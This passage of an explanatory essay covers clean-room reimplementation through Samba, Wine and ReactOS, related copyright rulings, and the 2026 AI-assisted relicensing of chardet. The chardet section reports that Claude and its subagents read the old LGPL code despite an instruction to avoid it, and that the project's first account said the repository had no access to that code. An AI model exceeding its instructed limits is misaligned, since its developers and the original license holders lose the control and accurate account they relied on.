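Tridgell objected when press reports called Samba's work reverse engineering, because the label implied that the team had examined Microsoft's code, which they avoided doing partly for legal reasons. He also argued that because Samba shared no code with Windows, there was no reason to expect it to have the same security holes.

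The password constant is a small exception. Allison got it by questioning a Microsoft employee, then confirmed it by looking at stored data, but not instructions, inside Microsoft's program.

Tridgell also suggested that after thirteen years of querying Microsoft's servers, the team might know the protocol better than Microsoft did. There is some support for this, because locktest found a fault in NT that Microsoft had apparently not noticed. But the team knew much less about why the servers behaved as they did. Tridgell could list exactly which locks Windows 95 refused, and could have made Samba refuse the same ones, without knowing the reason for the refusals. Someone who examined the Windows 95 code might have found it.

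### Where observation became too slow

With Windows 2000, Microsoft introduced Active Directory, a database of a company's users and computers. Servers called domain controllers keep copies of the database and check people's log-ins. Active Directory used modified versions of public protocols such as LDAP, for searching a directory, and Kerberos, for proving identity. Tridgell had assumed that Microsoft would move as many requests as possible to LDAP. But he told Antoniades that Windows clients still relied heavily on Microsoft's older remote procedure calls, even where an equivalent LDAP request existed, so a replacement controller had to support both.

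Samba could join an Active Directory network as an ordinary member after about six months' work. A member only has to send Microsoft's controller a few simple queries of the developers' choosing. Acting as a controller is harder because it means answering any query Windows sends. Each controller also holds a full copy of the database, so a faulty Samba controller might damage the data on Microsoft's machines too. In the 2003 interview, Tridgell thought a Samba controller ready for production was "a few months at least" away, but it took more than nine years.

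Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for documentation of Active Directory in September 1998 and, after Microsoft refused, complained to the European Commission that December. Tridgell recalls in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007) that Microsoft cited Samba's existence as proof that competitors didn't need documentation. Allison, representing the Free Software Foundation Europe at a hearing in November 2003, replied that the lack of documentation was holding back full compatibility. Microsoft was right that outsiders could build a file server without its help, but Samba's slow progress on the domain controller supports Allison's argument.

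The Commission decided in March 2004 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly and must provide the documentation. It appointed a trustee, Neil Barrett, from a list Microsoft had suggested. Microsoft announced several times that it was complying, but the Commission disagreed, relying on Barrett's evaluation. Microsoft also appealed, and during the appeal it settled with Sun, Novell and other companies for about $3.6 billion. Allison worked for Novell, so he could no longer take part directly, and Tridgell presented Samba's evidence to the court in April 2006. The court ruled for the Commission on 17 September 2007.

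Microsoft then offered the documents for a single payment of 10,000 euros. A license for its patents cost extra and required a royalty on every copy, which free software projects can't collect. *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007), a press release from the campaign group FFII, put the royalty at 0.4 percent of sales and called the deal a danger to open-source businesses. Tridgell was also dismayed, until Barrett suggested that he talk to the head of Microsoft's licensing team. Over several weeks and eight drafts of the agreement, they made about fifty changes.

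On 20 December 2007, a new foundation signed the agreement and paid the fee on behalf of free-software projects (Samba, 2007). Developers who signed up could read the documents in confidence and publish the code they wrote from them. Microsoft had to keep the documents up to date, help correct errors, and list the patents it considered relevant. It could not assert any others against software based on the documents.

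According to Tridgell's *The PFIF Agreement* (2007), Samba's developers write a client first, use it to build a set of tests, and use both as a guide to writing the server. His team therefore asked Microsoft to remove "server" from the agreement's name for what licensees could build. They also made sure that they could go on publishing what they already knew, even if the same facts now appeared in Microsoft's confidential documents.

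The confidentiality mattered little because Microsoft made the documents public. TaoSecurity's *Microsoft Protocols Programs* (2008) reported in February that they could be downloaded in two files totaling 314 megabytes. By April, Microsoft (2008) said it had posted more than 44,000 pages for its various products.

### What the documents added, and Samba today

Samba 4.0 came out on 11 December 2012, after ten years' work, and included the first free-software server compatible with Active Directory. A Samba controller could join a network run by Microsoft's controllers, and a Microsoft controller could join one run by Samba's, which had been impossible in 2003. Samba (2012) credited the official documents and the testing that Microsoft's engineers had done with it. The Register (2012) pointed out that Microsoft had given this help under a legal agreement rather than voluntarily.

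The developers probably learned from the documents about many requests that would have taken years to find by watching network traffic, but the release still came five years after the agreement. The team also couldn't simply trust the documents. The public ones from the 1990s were wrong in places, according to Tridgell, and the oplock case shows that a test could uncover a rule the specification had left out. There is less evidence of particular errors in the later documents, because Samba's announcement doesn't name any. But Microsoft had begun checking them in 2002 after a settlement with the US government, according to Kicillof, Grieskamp and Binder in *Microsoft's Protocol Documentation Program*. Microsoft first built its test suites to check its own specifications and later used them on other companies' software, according to its *Interoperability Test Tools*.

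Samba's developers also shared their knowledge with Microsoft. Tridgell had contributed to the 1997 specification that Microsoft mainly wrote, and by 2012 members of the Samba team had helped Microsoft produce its protocol documentation. By then, most companies that wrote SMB servers were testing their products with Samba's test suite.

Samba is still in active development, and its website listed version 4.24.6 as the current stable release in August 2026. Microsoft still sends people to the project's conference. In a 2026 presentation there, *XP26 Galatzer Interop session*, Galatzer counts more than 100,000 pages of technical documents, updated monthly. The slides describe the writing as a "human led, agentic workflow", which presumably means that AI agents do some of it. The workflow includes a review for ambiguities and a simulation of implementing the protocol. Samba also still ships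 locktest, which the team runs to find differences between Samba and Windows, according to its manual page (Vernooij, 2026, *LOCKTEST(1)*).

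## How have Wine and ReactOS rebuilt Windows, and how close have they come?

Samba reproduces one service that Windows machines offer over a network, while Wine and ReactOS reproduce the functions that almost every Windows program relies on. A program calls these functions, which are in library files that come with Windows, to open a file, draw a window or play a sound. Together, they are called the Windows API (application programming interface). There are more than 10,000 of them, according to Wine's *Writing Conformance tests*, an old guide for the project's developers.

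Wine, which began in 1993, supplies its own versions of these functions on top of another operating system, usually Linux. ReactOS, which dates its first recorded code change to January 1996, is a complete operating system with its own kernel, the part that controls the hardware and shares it among programs.

Wine and ReactOS open files differently. Under Wine, the program calls Wine's version of the Windows function, which converts the Windows file name into a Linux one and passes the request to Linux. Linux finds the file and reads the disk. If the request fails, Wine converts the Linux error number into the one Windows would have returned. Under ReactOS, the library function calls ReactOS's own kernel, which has to find the file and operate the disk through a driver, a program that controls one piece of hardware. The developers want ReactOS to run drivers that hardware companies wrote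 for Windows, so its kernel also has to match the Windows kernel in every way those drivers depend on.

Wine's developers can't ignore the kernel entirely, because some games install their own drivers, usually to prevent copying or cheating. The game *Arknights: Endfield* crashed until November 2026 because Wine lacked a kernel function that returns the name of a program's file, according to Linux Adictos' *WINE 11.23 llega con soporte para ARM64 en macOS*.

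Wine's name is short for "Wine Is Not an Emulator", meaning that it doesn't imitate a processor. A Windows program therefore runs at full speed, but only on a processor that can execute its instructions (Wine, 2005).

### From a crash to a test

Wine's developers usually start from a program that fails. One bug they fixed in October 2026 was in InternetQueryOptionW, a function that reports internet settings. Linux Adictos' *WINE 11.20 llega con mejoras en ARM64EC* lists it among 24 repairs. The function crashed if a program asked for the user name of the proxy (a server that relays web traffic) without supplying any space for the answer. Windows programmers do this on purpose, calling a function once with no space to learn how long the answer is, and then again with the right amount.

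A developer who meets a crash like this can go through the following steps.

1. Run the program under Wine with call logging on. OpenNET's *Новые версии Wine 11.20 и Wine-staging 11.20* (2026) describes the setting, called "relay", which records the arguments and the return value of each function the program calls. Here the log would probably end with a call to InternetQueryOptionW in which the address for the answer was zero.
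2. Write a small test that makes the same call on real Windows and notes what comes back: whether the function reports success, which error number it sets, and what length it gives.
3. Run the test on several versions of Windows, in case they differ.
4. Change Wine until the test gives the same results there, and submit the test with the change.

The second and third steps don't involve Wine at all, so someone who has only Windows can contribute tests. For people who don't own every version, the project runs a service called TestBot, and Wine's *Conformance Tests* asks contributors to check each new test there before submitting it. A companion program named Marvin finds submissions that change a test, reruns the test on every Windows system the service has, and mails the author the results. Before either existed, *Writing Conformance Tests* (Dunn, 2009) advised newcomers to try a test on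 Wine and at least one version of Windows, then check the shared results to see how it did on other systems.

Sometimes the log shows a call to a function that Wine doesn't have yet. The project keeps a list of the functions in each Windows library and marks the missing ones as "stubs". To add one, a developer finds out what information the function takes, declares it in the right file, and writes it. Wine's *Developer Hints* uses a drawing function, PolyPatBlt, as its example. New programs still run into stubs. In autumn 2026, the benchmark Cinebench 2026 and the music program VirtualDJ 2026 failed because each called a function that Wine lacked.

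The developers mark the checks within a test in four ways.

| Mark | When to use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ok | For a result that Windows gives | Counts any other result as a failure |
| todo_wine | Windows gives this result and Wine doesn't yet | Counts Wine's wrong result as known work, and reports when Wine begins to get it right |
| skip | The machine lacks something the check needs | Notes that the test left the check out |
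| broken | Some version of Windows gives a result that the developers consider wrong | Accepts the result from Windows but not from Wine |

A Wine test report can show no failures even where Wine behaves differently from Windows, because developers mark known differences as todo. A sample in Wine's old guide reads "86 tests executed, 5 marked as todo, 0 failures", which means that Wine differed from Windows on five of the points tested.

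Wine's developers use the "broken" mark when versions of Windows behave differently, as Tridgell found NT and Windows 95 did with locks. The mark records in the test which behavior they chose, so others can dispute the choice.

According to the guide, such tests are the most accurate form of documentation for the API, if not the most complete. That seems fair, since a test that passes on every Windows machine can't be wrong about those machines, whereas a manual can. But the test doesn't explain the result.

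### Who may write code for Wine

Wine bans its developers from looking at Microsoft's code, and its developer FAQ also excludes anyone who saw Windows source code before joining, whether it was stolen, disclosed under a confidentiality agreement, or recovered by disassembly. The FAQ makes some exceptions for add-on components, namely the ATL and MFC libraries and the support library for C programs.

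In August 2007 a would-be contributor to Wine asked whether he could join if he had seen the source but promised not to copy or consult it. Alexandre Julliard, who leads the project, refused, saying, "We can't afford to take any risks in that area" (Julliard, 2007, *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*).

This is a precaution, since reading someone's code doesn't itself infringe copyright but makes it much easier to accuse the reader of copying. Unlike Compaq, Wine doesn't have people who have read the original code write specifications for its developers, so the project loses whatever they know about why Windows behaves as it does.

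### A signature in the wrong order

Linux Adictos' *WINE 11.21 llega mejorando el soporte para cuentas* lists a bug in how Wine checked digital signatures that stopped FL Studio 26.1.5, a music production program, from starting.

A digital signature lets a computer check who produced a file and whether anyone has changed it. The signer collects a few facts, such as the type of the data, the time of signing, and a hash of the file, then hashes them together and signs the result with a private key. To check the signature, the computer hashes the facts again and compares its result with the signer's. Changing the order of the facts changes the hash, so the standard requires both sides to sort them the same way first.

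Suppose the sorted order is type, hash, time. The signing tool behind FL Studio's signature apparently stored these facts unsorted, say as time, type, hash, and calculated the signer's hash in that order. Wine followed the standard and sorted them first, so it hashed the bytes in a different order, got a different result, and rejected the signature. Windows evidently accepts it, probably because it hashes the facts in the order they appear in the file.

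Wine followed the standard, while the signing tool broke it and Windows accepted the signature anyway. But a user who bought FL Studio would conclude that Wine was broken, so the developers changed Wine. A programmer working only from the standard would have written the version that failed, and a tester doing the same would have missed the problem, because the test needs a signature that the standard doesn't allow.

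Two bugs from the previous release show other forms of the same dependence. The game *Pure Pinball* uses textures (the images that cover objects on the screen) after telling the system to discard them. This presumably works on Windows because the old data is still in memory. No manual guarantees this behavior, and it would be hard to establish by testing, because what remains in discarded memory depends on what else the machine has been doing.

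In the other case, one of Microsoft's own files, an XML library for 64-bit programs, wouldn't load. A 64-bit program has 64 bits for each memory address, but versions of Windows before 8.1 gave programs only addresses that fit in 44, so old code could safely use the other 20 bits for something else. Wine didn't keep to that limit, and an address that needs the extra bits would break such code. The fault came from a regularity of the old systems rather than from any single function, and nobody had tested for it because nobody had thought of it as behavior.

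Matching Windows this closely can also carry over its security flaws, as when Wine reproduced one in the way Windows handled metafiles, an old picture format.

### How close Wine has come

Wine took fifteen years to reach version 1.0, in 2008. It now has one main release a year, with development releases every two weeks in between. Wine 11.0, released in January 2026, contains about 6,300 changes and more than 600 bug fixes from the previous year, according to the developers' count quoted in LWN's *Wine 11.0 released* (2026). It also completed a new way of running 32-bit Windows programs on 64-bit systems, which had been experimental since Wine 9.0.

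The newest development release, Wine 11.23, came out on 27 November 2026 and is the first to run directly on Apple's own processors. Earlier versions ran there through Apple's translation software, as Mynavi News' *Wine 11.23公開、AppleシリコンでのArm64ネイティブ動作に対応* (2026) explains. Most Windows programs still need translation because they contain instructions for Intel-type processors. The developers released the new version only as source code. Phoronix expects Wine 12.0 early in 2027 (*Wine 11.21 Released With Better WoW64 OpenGL Performance*).

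Wine's lists of fixed bugs give a sense of the work that remains. Three of the last four development releases fixed 84 bugs in total. Some affected new software, but a surprising number affected old programs, including the accounting package QuickBooks 2008, the first *RollerCoaster Tycoon* and the 1998 game *Incoming*. After 33 years, a program from the 1990s can still depend on Windows behavior that Wine's developers haven't reproduced. The work has no obvious end, because there are an enormous number of Windows programs and people report bugs only in those they have tried. For the same reason, these bugs don't mean that Wine is a poor copy.

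Repairs can also break programs that used to work. Wine 11.20 moved the code for CD drives from one component to another. Two programs that read discs, FindVUK and CUERipper, stopped working in that version, probably because of the move, and the developers fixed both problems in 11.23, six weeks later. The automatic tests didn't prevent the failures, perhaps because few of the machines that run them have a disc in a drive.

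There is no percentage for how much of Windows Wine reproduces, and it's hard to see how anyone could calculate one. Counting functions would give equal weight to one that every program calls and one that almost none do. Counting tests would reflect how diligent the test writers were. So users rate whole programs instead. In Wine's application database, the ratings run from Platinum, for a program that works perfectly without any adjustment, down to Garbage. These ratings help users judge whether a particular program will run, but each comes from a volunteer who chose to try that program on one machine with one version of Wine.

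Valve's use of Wine is better evidence. Valve runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and its Proton software lets people play Windows games on Linux. GamingOnLinux's *Windows compatibility layer Wine 11 arrives bringing masses of improvements to Linux* (2026) describes Wine as a major part of Proton. Valve also sells a handheld console, the Steam Deck, and most of the games people play on it are Windows games running through Proton. Valve wouldn't have built a product on Wine if it usually failed. Still, games are a favorable case in one respect, because most of their processing is for graphics, and Proton adds other components that translate Microsoft's graphics functions into ones that Linux drivers support.

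### The accusation against ReactOS

ReactOS grew out of FreeWin95, a project to make a free version of Windows 95. Root.cz's *ReactOS slaví 30 let vývoje otevřeného operačního systému kompatibilního s Windows* says that its members tried to plan the whole system in detail before writing any code. Jason Filby, tired of the lack of progress, took over and turned the project toward Windows NT. By 2006 ReactOS had a basic desktop.

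On 17 January 2006 a developer, Hartmut Birr, told the ReactOS mailing list that he was leaving. Asked why, he said he had compared disassembled code from Windows 2000 and XP with ReactOS and believed that some developers were writing ReactOS from disassembly. When others asked for proof, he posted a listing from Windows XP beside one from ReactOS.

Both showed the routine that runs whenever a program calls the kernel. The routine switches to the kernel's area of memory and saves the program's registers there, in a fixed layout, so the program can resume later. Alex Ionescu, who wrote the ReactOS version, agreed that the two were nearly the same. He added that his was even closer to Windows Server 2003, and he defended most of the similarities.

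| What matched | Ionescu's explanation |
|---|---|
| The order in which the routine saved the registers | The layout of the record allows only one order |
| A check that two addresses are equal | A programmer can compare them in only one way |
| A marker, BADB0D00, in the record | Anyone who has analyzed many Windows crash reports knows it |
| What the routine did if the check failed | None |

Birr himself pointed out the gap in the last row. If the two addresses differ, something has gone badly wrong, so Windows makes up a record of an invalid instruction and jumps to the code that handles that error. ReactOS did the same, with the same values, though Birr thought this made no sense in ReactOS as it was then.

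The last row is the strongest evidence of copying. IBM's number 4,197 had to appear in a clone because programs jumped to that byte. Other software may also read the layout of the saved registers, so a match there is weak evidence of copying. But hardly any program can depend on how the kernel responds to this kind of fault, so copying explains a matching response better than compatibility does.

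Birr's listings don't show a straight copy of XP, though. One field in the record that each kernel keeps for a running thread is at offset 0x140 in XP and 0xD7 in ReactOS, which fits Ionescu's remark about Server 2003.

Ionescu admitted that he had looked at disassembly, seen the check and copied it. He also said that some parts, written eighteen months earlier, came from somebody else's disassembly, and that he hadn't fully understood them at the time. He argued that his comments and structure proved he now understood them, and contrasted his work with an older ReactOS routine that he called an exact, uncommented duplicate of Windows code.

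Some colleagues accepted this, and one wrote that a clean room might have produced much the same result. Steven Edwards asked why Ionescu had needed disassembly, and whether somebody could have written a driver that deliberately misused the call to see what Windows did. Edwards also pointed out that neat comments are no defense if the method broke the rules.

### The audit

ReactOS's written policy allowed developers to study disassembled Windows code but not to include it. They disagreed about how they could use what they learned from it. Joseph Galbraith proposed the strict two-team procedure, with specifications in plain English and no discussion between the teams. Another developer thought pseudocode (an informal outline of a program's steps) should also be acceptable. Aleksey Bragin asked whether a number found in the code counted as information that others could use. Phoenix's lawyers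 would have faced the same difficulty with a very detailed specification.

The project eventually required separate people to examine Windows code and to write the replacement. Its audit also addressed leaked Microsoft source code, because Edwards had reported that four developers had had access to it. The auditors compared suspicious passages with disassembled Windows code and looked for unexplained numbers and long stretches of uncommented assembly language (the human-readable form of machine instructions). These checks couldn't find everything. They were also awkward, because telling whether code came from Windows requires looking at Windows, and a person who has done that shouldn't then write the replacement.

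A reader who commented on OSnews' *ReactOS suspending development* put the disputed code at fewer than 50 lines, but the project froze contributions for a while and closed its download page. In September 2007, with the audit nearly finished, it removed the notice from its home page. It treated the audit as an internal matter and didn't publish detailed findings, so outsiders know that the project was satisfied but not what it found or replaced.

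Wine's developers wanted more than that. In September 2006 one of them, Dan, wrote in *LPGL functions in Reactos that are stub in Wine* that ReactOS's developers could do little more for Wine than report bugs until an outside auditor had cleared ReactOS. In March 2007 someone wrote on Wine's mailing list that the project would refuse any code with the slightest sign of having come from ReactOS. Another person asked in reply what had happened to Wine's own audit, which Julliard had last described, a year earlier, as half done.

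A clean-room rule tends to exclude the people who know most about the original, and ReactOS also lost Ionescu. In *A New Direction*, Ionescu explains that he left on friendly terms because a new job would bring him into contact with Microsoft's employees and resources, which conflicted with his work on the project.

### A Microsoft engineer's claim

In July 2019, Axel Rietschin, a Windows kernel engineer at Microsoft, wrote on Quora that ReactOS was "a ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel". The Research Kernel was Windows source code that Microsoft licensed to universities and that others later posted online, as MSPoweruser's *A ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel* reports.

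His evidence was mainly matching names. According to OSnews' *ReactOS a ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel claims Microsoft kernel engineer*, he said that internal functions and data structures had exactly the same names in both kernels, although Microsoft had not included those names in its public symbols. Symbols are files that list the names removed by compiling, and Microsoft publishes some of them to help programmers find faults. He said that the names of macros, which are abbreviations in source code that the compiler expands before doing anything else, also matched.

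The replies came from users of the ReactOS forum rather than from the project officially. In the thread *ReactOS ‘a ripoff of the Windows Research Kernel’ claims Microsoft kernel engineer* (2019), one wrote that Rietschin had offered no evidence and that Microsoft had made the names public long ago. Another said Rietschin could have pointed to a passage of ReactOS, all of which is online, and invited people with legal access to the Windows source to compare. One poster disagreed, saying that builds Microsoft had released by mistake could explain the private names but not the particular programming trick Rietschin had described.

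Matching function names are weak evidence of copying, since the fuller symbol files have leaked from Microsoft before and anyone could have learned the names from them. Matching macro names are harder to explain because compiling normally removes them. But some appear in files that Microsoft gives to driver writers, and source text can survive in the error messages of test builds, so a match isn't proof. The 2006 audit doesn't help much because it compared ReactOS with compiled Windows code, where macro names would be missing. Rietschin said he had only "glanced" at the code, and without a published comparison his claim remains unproven, though it is a little stronger than people on the forum acknowledged.

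### Where ReactOS stands

*ReactOS 0.4.16* (2026), a news report from 30 August, reports 2,808 changes and 381 closed bug reports since the previous version a year and a half earlier. The developers still class the system as alpha, an early version for testing. The new release has a graphical installer and a new disk driver, and it fixes a slowdown with NVIDIA graphics drivers. Linuxiac's *ReactOS 0.4.16 Released with New Graphical Installer and Wine 10 Work* attributes the slowdown to the kernel, which ran out of the entries it uses to track memory when it loaded third-party drivers.

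ReactOS works much better in virtual machines than on real hardware. IlSoftware.it's *ReactOS cambia passo con ISO unica e nuovo driver di archiviazione* (May 2026) reported that it ran without difficulty in VMware and VirtualBox but often crashed while starting on physical PCs, because of problems with disk controllers, power management or the connections between components. The new disk driver may have helped since then. As of January 2026, the 64-bit edition also couldn't run 32-bit programs, while Wine completed its own support for them that month.

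People attribute ReactOS's slow progress partly to the size of the job. Wine's developers can leave disks, memory and networks to Linux, while ReactOS's developers have to write the code for all of these themselves and make it work with drivers whose code they can't see. Mistakes also do more damage, because a fault in Wine usually stops one program, whereas a fault in a kernel can stop the whole machine.

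The two projects also differ in staffing. ReactOS depends on volunteers and donations. A developer who led the 0.4.15 release wrote on ReactOS's news page that the German association behind the project had hired them full time in May 2025. Companies including CodeWeavers have paid Wine developers for years. Wine received 6,300 changes in a year, compared with about 1,900 a year for ReactOS. The comparison is rough because changes vary in size, but ReactOS has the larger task and receives less than a third as many changes.

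The audit slowed ReactOS development, as Linuxiac reports in *ReactOS Celebrates 30 Years of Chasing Windows Compatibility* (2026), but it can't account for most of the delay. Version 0.4.0 came out in February 2016, nearly ten years after 0.3.0, and the audit took up less than two of those years.

For most of its history, ReactOS has tried to match one fixed version of Windows, Server 2003, and more than twenty years later it hasn't fully done so. The most common explanation, that Windows keeps changing, is therefore incomplete. Holwerda (2026), in *ReactOS 0.4.16 released*, says the developers will always be "chasing a moving target", though he also thinks ReactOS might become usable in its own right. While the project worked toward Server 2003, hardware companies stopped writing drivers for such old systems, and newer programs began to call functions that Server 2003 never had.

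Targeting an old version of Windows also kept ReactOS from using newer code from Wine, which supplies much of its API. That code relies on functions from later versions of Windows, so for years the developers stayed with Wine 2 and 3. Toward the end of work on 0.4.15, they gave up strict compatibility with Server 2003 and began to move to Wine 10. In July 2026 they added their first system call (a request that programs make directly to the kernel) from Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007. According to WinFuture's *Windows-Alternative* (2026), the call didn't do anything yet.

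## When does a rewrite count as independent of the original?

The dispute over ReactOS was mainly about how closely two pieces of code matched and what the programmers had seen, and courts look at the same two things. Under US copyright law, someone who writes the same thing as another author without copying it hasn't infringed. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if by some magic a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" wrote the same poem, he would be its author. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it when the accused had access to the original and the two works are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects.

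### What outsiders may study and match

Wanting a compatible product doesn't excuse copying the code. Franklin copied Apple's operating system programs so that its computer could run Apple II software. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright covers a program even when it is stored only as machine code in a chip. The judges regarded full compatibility as a commercial aim that had no bearing on whether Apple's code was protected.

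Copying code to learn how it works can be fair use, which is copying that US law permits without the owner's consent. Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console, so its engineers disassembled three of Sega's games and wrote a manual on how a cartridge must work with the console. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), an appeals court ruled that this was fair use because disassembly was the only way to reach the unprotected ideas in the code and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. The court again found fair use in Sony v. Connectix (2000), even though Connectix's engineers had copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS many times and run it inside their emulator during development. The product they sold contained none of Sony's code.

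Google wrote its own code for the Java functions in Android but copied about 11,500 lines of declarations to match Java's interface. Declarations fix each function's name and how programs call it. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the copying was fair use because it let programmers use skills they already had on a new platform. The Court didn't decide whether copyright covers declarations.

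The EU's Court of Justice answered a similar question more directly in SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012). World Programming had written software that ran scripts made for SAS's statistics package. Its programmers never saw SAS's source code and worked from the manuals and a licensed copy of the program. The court held that copyright in a program doesn't extend to what the program does, its programming language or the format of its data files.

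The court was applying the EU's Software Directive, which lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it. A license can't take that right away, and it covers work like Tridgell's probing of Microsoft's servers. The directive allows disassembly without the owner's consent only where it is indispensable for making an independent program work with others and the information needed isn't readily available.

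### What a clean room proves

None of these rulings required a clean room. The clearest example of one helping in court is NEC v. Intel (1989), though the accused programmer hadn't worked in one. He had disassembled Intel's microcode, the tiny program inside a processor that carries out each instruction, before writing NEC's. NEC then hired an engineer who hadn't seen Intel's code to write microcode for the same job. The engineer's version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as the programmer's did. The judge took this as strong evidence that the hardware and the task had forced the similarities, and NEC won even though its programmer had read Intel's code.

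In Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), an employee who had brought his former employer's code to Altai used it for about 30 percent of a program. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight programmers who hadn't worked on it rewrite those parts without seeing the old code. Altai paid damages for the first version, but the rewritten one didn't infringe. The appeals court compared the programs with a method that US courts still use:

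1. Describe the original at several levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines.
2. At each level, remove whatever efficiency required, whatever compatibility or the hardware dictated, and whatever was already public.
3. Compare what is left with the accused program.

Step 2 would probably remove the PC screen routine's entry point and the order of the saved registers in ReactOS, but not ReactOS's odd response to a failed check.

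A clean room is a way to prove independence, though the law doesn't require one. It helps mainly by removing access to the original, one of the two facts from which a court infers copying. A company can win without a clean room, as NEC did, and might lose with one if its specification included protected expression from the original. Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy* quotes the programmer antirez, who called the method "just an optimization in case of litigation".

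### A rewrite in five days

Dan Blanchard had reason to collect such opinions because he maintains chardet, a free Python library that guesses how a text file is encoded. Programs sometimes have to guess because the same byte can stand for different letters in different encodings. The byte E9, for example, is é in the Windows encoding for Western Europe and й in the one for Cyrillic. Chardet gets more than 130 million downloads a month.

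Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detector from C++ to Python. It came under the LGPL, a license that lets anyone use a library but requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Blanchard took over in 2012. The license kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015. In 2021, Blanchard wrote that he had no way to change the license (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

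Five years later Blanchard used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite chardet. He gave it a list of requirements, an empty repository and instructions not to use LGPL code, and finished in five days. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March and lists it as 41 times as fast as version 6. Blanchard kept the library's name but released the new version under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including in closed products.

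Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to relicense the project. He wrote that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard agreed about the exposure. In a reply quoted in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that the strict separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here". He argued that the separation was only a means to an end, and that he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

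Blanchard's long experience with the old chardet code wouldn't have mattered if he had only written the specification. The man who wrote Compaq's specification had read IBM's listing too, but he handed over his document, whereas Blanchard reviewed, tested and revised everything Claude produced. Claude, which wrote the new code, had almost certainly trained on chardet. It also read some of the old files during the work, although Blanchard's first reply had said that the new repository had no access to them. He later went through the transcripts and published what he found.

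| What Claude read | Who started it | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|
| A file that sorts encodings by era | Blanchard | The classification |
| The script that prepares training text, and a list of languages | Blanchard | Which languages use which encodings, and substitutes for missing characters |
| The opening file of two old versions | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Names and types of function parameters |
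| The old main detector file, all 567 lines | Claude's subagents (helpers it starts for side tasks) | A threshold of 0.20, default settings, and a table that renames old encodings |

The last row is the serious one, but the file can't have shaped the detection engine, which Claude had finished and committed two days earlier. Blanchard adds that he wrote 510 of the 567 lines. He counted them with git blame, which credits each line to whoever last changed it, so a line of Pilgrim's that he had only reformatted would count as his.

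### What the similarity scores can settle

The same tool attributes no lines of version 7 to Pilgrim, compared with 1,207 lines of version 6. This is weak evidence of independence, because retyping the whole program in slightly different words would probably give the same result.

JPlag, a tool for detecting copied student programs, ignores names and layout and compares the sequence of programming constructs, so renaming or reformatting code is less likely to hide copying. It gave versions 6 and 7 an average similarity of 0.04 percent and a maximum of 1.30 percent. The average can be low even when most of the old program survives. If a program of 1,000 units grows to 49,000 and keeps 800 of the original units, those 800 are 80 percent of the old program but, counted in both versions, only 3.2 percent of the combined total. Something like this happened between versions 5.2 and 6, which had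 an average of 3.3 percent and a maximum of 80. Blanchard himself says that version 6 kept the old detection code and was still a derivative of it. The maximum is therefore the figure that matters, and the 1.30 percent for versions 6 and 7 came from three short matches: some import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to look like a row of settings.

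A third tool, Copydetect, found an average similarity of 3.3 percent between versions 6 and 7. Its highest score for a single file was 59 percent, but that file has only three lines, which almost any Python package would contain.

Corbet points out that a low similarity score doesn't prove that a rewrite is independent. If someone had Claude translate chardet into Lisp, the score would be very low, but most people would call the result a derivative. Chardet's history supports his point. Pilgrim's Python presumably looked little like Mozilla's C++, but Blanchard accepted for years that Mozilla's license applied to it. A translation keeps the original's structure, so one has to compare the structure of the two programs.

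Version 7 of chardet is a new design rather than a translation of the old one. The old chardet ran many small detectors in parallel, each built for one encoding or family. Each detector moved through a table of states byte by byte and kept a running score, and chardet chose the encoding with the highest score. Version 7 runs twelve stages in sequence. It looks for a marker at the start of the file, checks for plain ASCII and valid UTF-8, rules out every encoding in which some of the bytes would be invalid, and scores pairs of bytes for the encodings that remain. Blanchard also compared version 7 with detectors from Google, IBM and a Firefox developer, which use much the same techniques. These detectors serve the same purpose as NEC's outside engineer, but they are less clearly independent, since IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet and the Firefox developer worked at Mozilla.

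Blanchard's argument is weaker for a table, found in both versions, that treats "ascii" as Windows-1252 and "euc-kr" as CP949. ASCII is a subset of many encodings, so choosing Windows-1252 was a decision, though Blanchard calls these mappings facts that anyone would find in the Unicode specification. Claude's subagents had also read the old renaming table. The better defense is that programs written for chardet expect those answers, so a compatible library has to give them.

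Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7 must carry the LGPL. He wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable expression that survived from the earlier versions or put forward another workable theory of a violation. He added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT license himself. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker says he is probably right about copyright. The measurements support him, and anyone who doubts them can look for a counterexample, because both versions and the transcripts are public. Pilgrim's argument that exposure alone decides the question is hard to reconcile with NEC v. Intel.

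### After March

On 24 March Blanchard changed the license again, to 0BSD, which has no conditions. He wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold a copyright in code that an AI wrote. Meeker noticed that the Python foundation's FAQ lists neither MIT nor 0BSD among the licenses it accepts for the standard library, though she doubts this would be an obstacle.

Some of chardet's users aren't persuaded. In July, Anavi (2026) proposed in *python3-chardet* that Yocto, a project for building Linux systems for devices, adopt version 7.4.3. Yocto's maintainers refused, citing the dispute and an earlier note that Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading a detailed analysis of the case that would take a long time, and that anyone using chardet commercially should call their lawyer in the meantime.

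Much of the anger was about the name. Blanchard kept it so that users would get the faster version automatically, and he concedes that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. Meeker regards the name as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control it after so many years, but that would not settle the copyright question.

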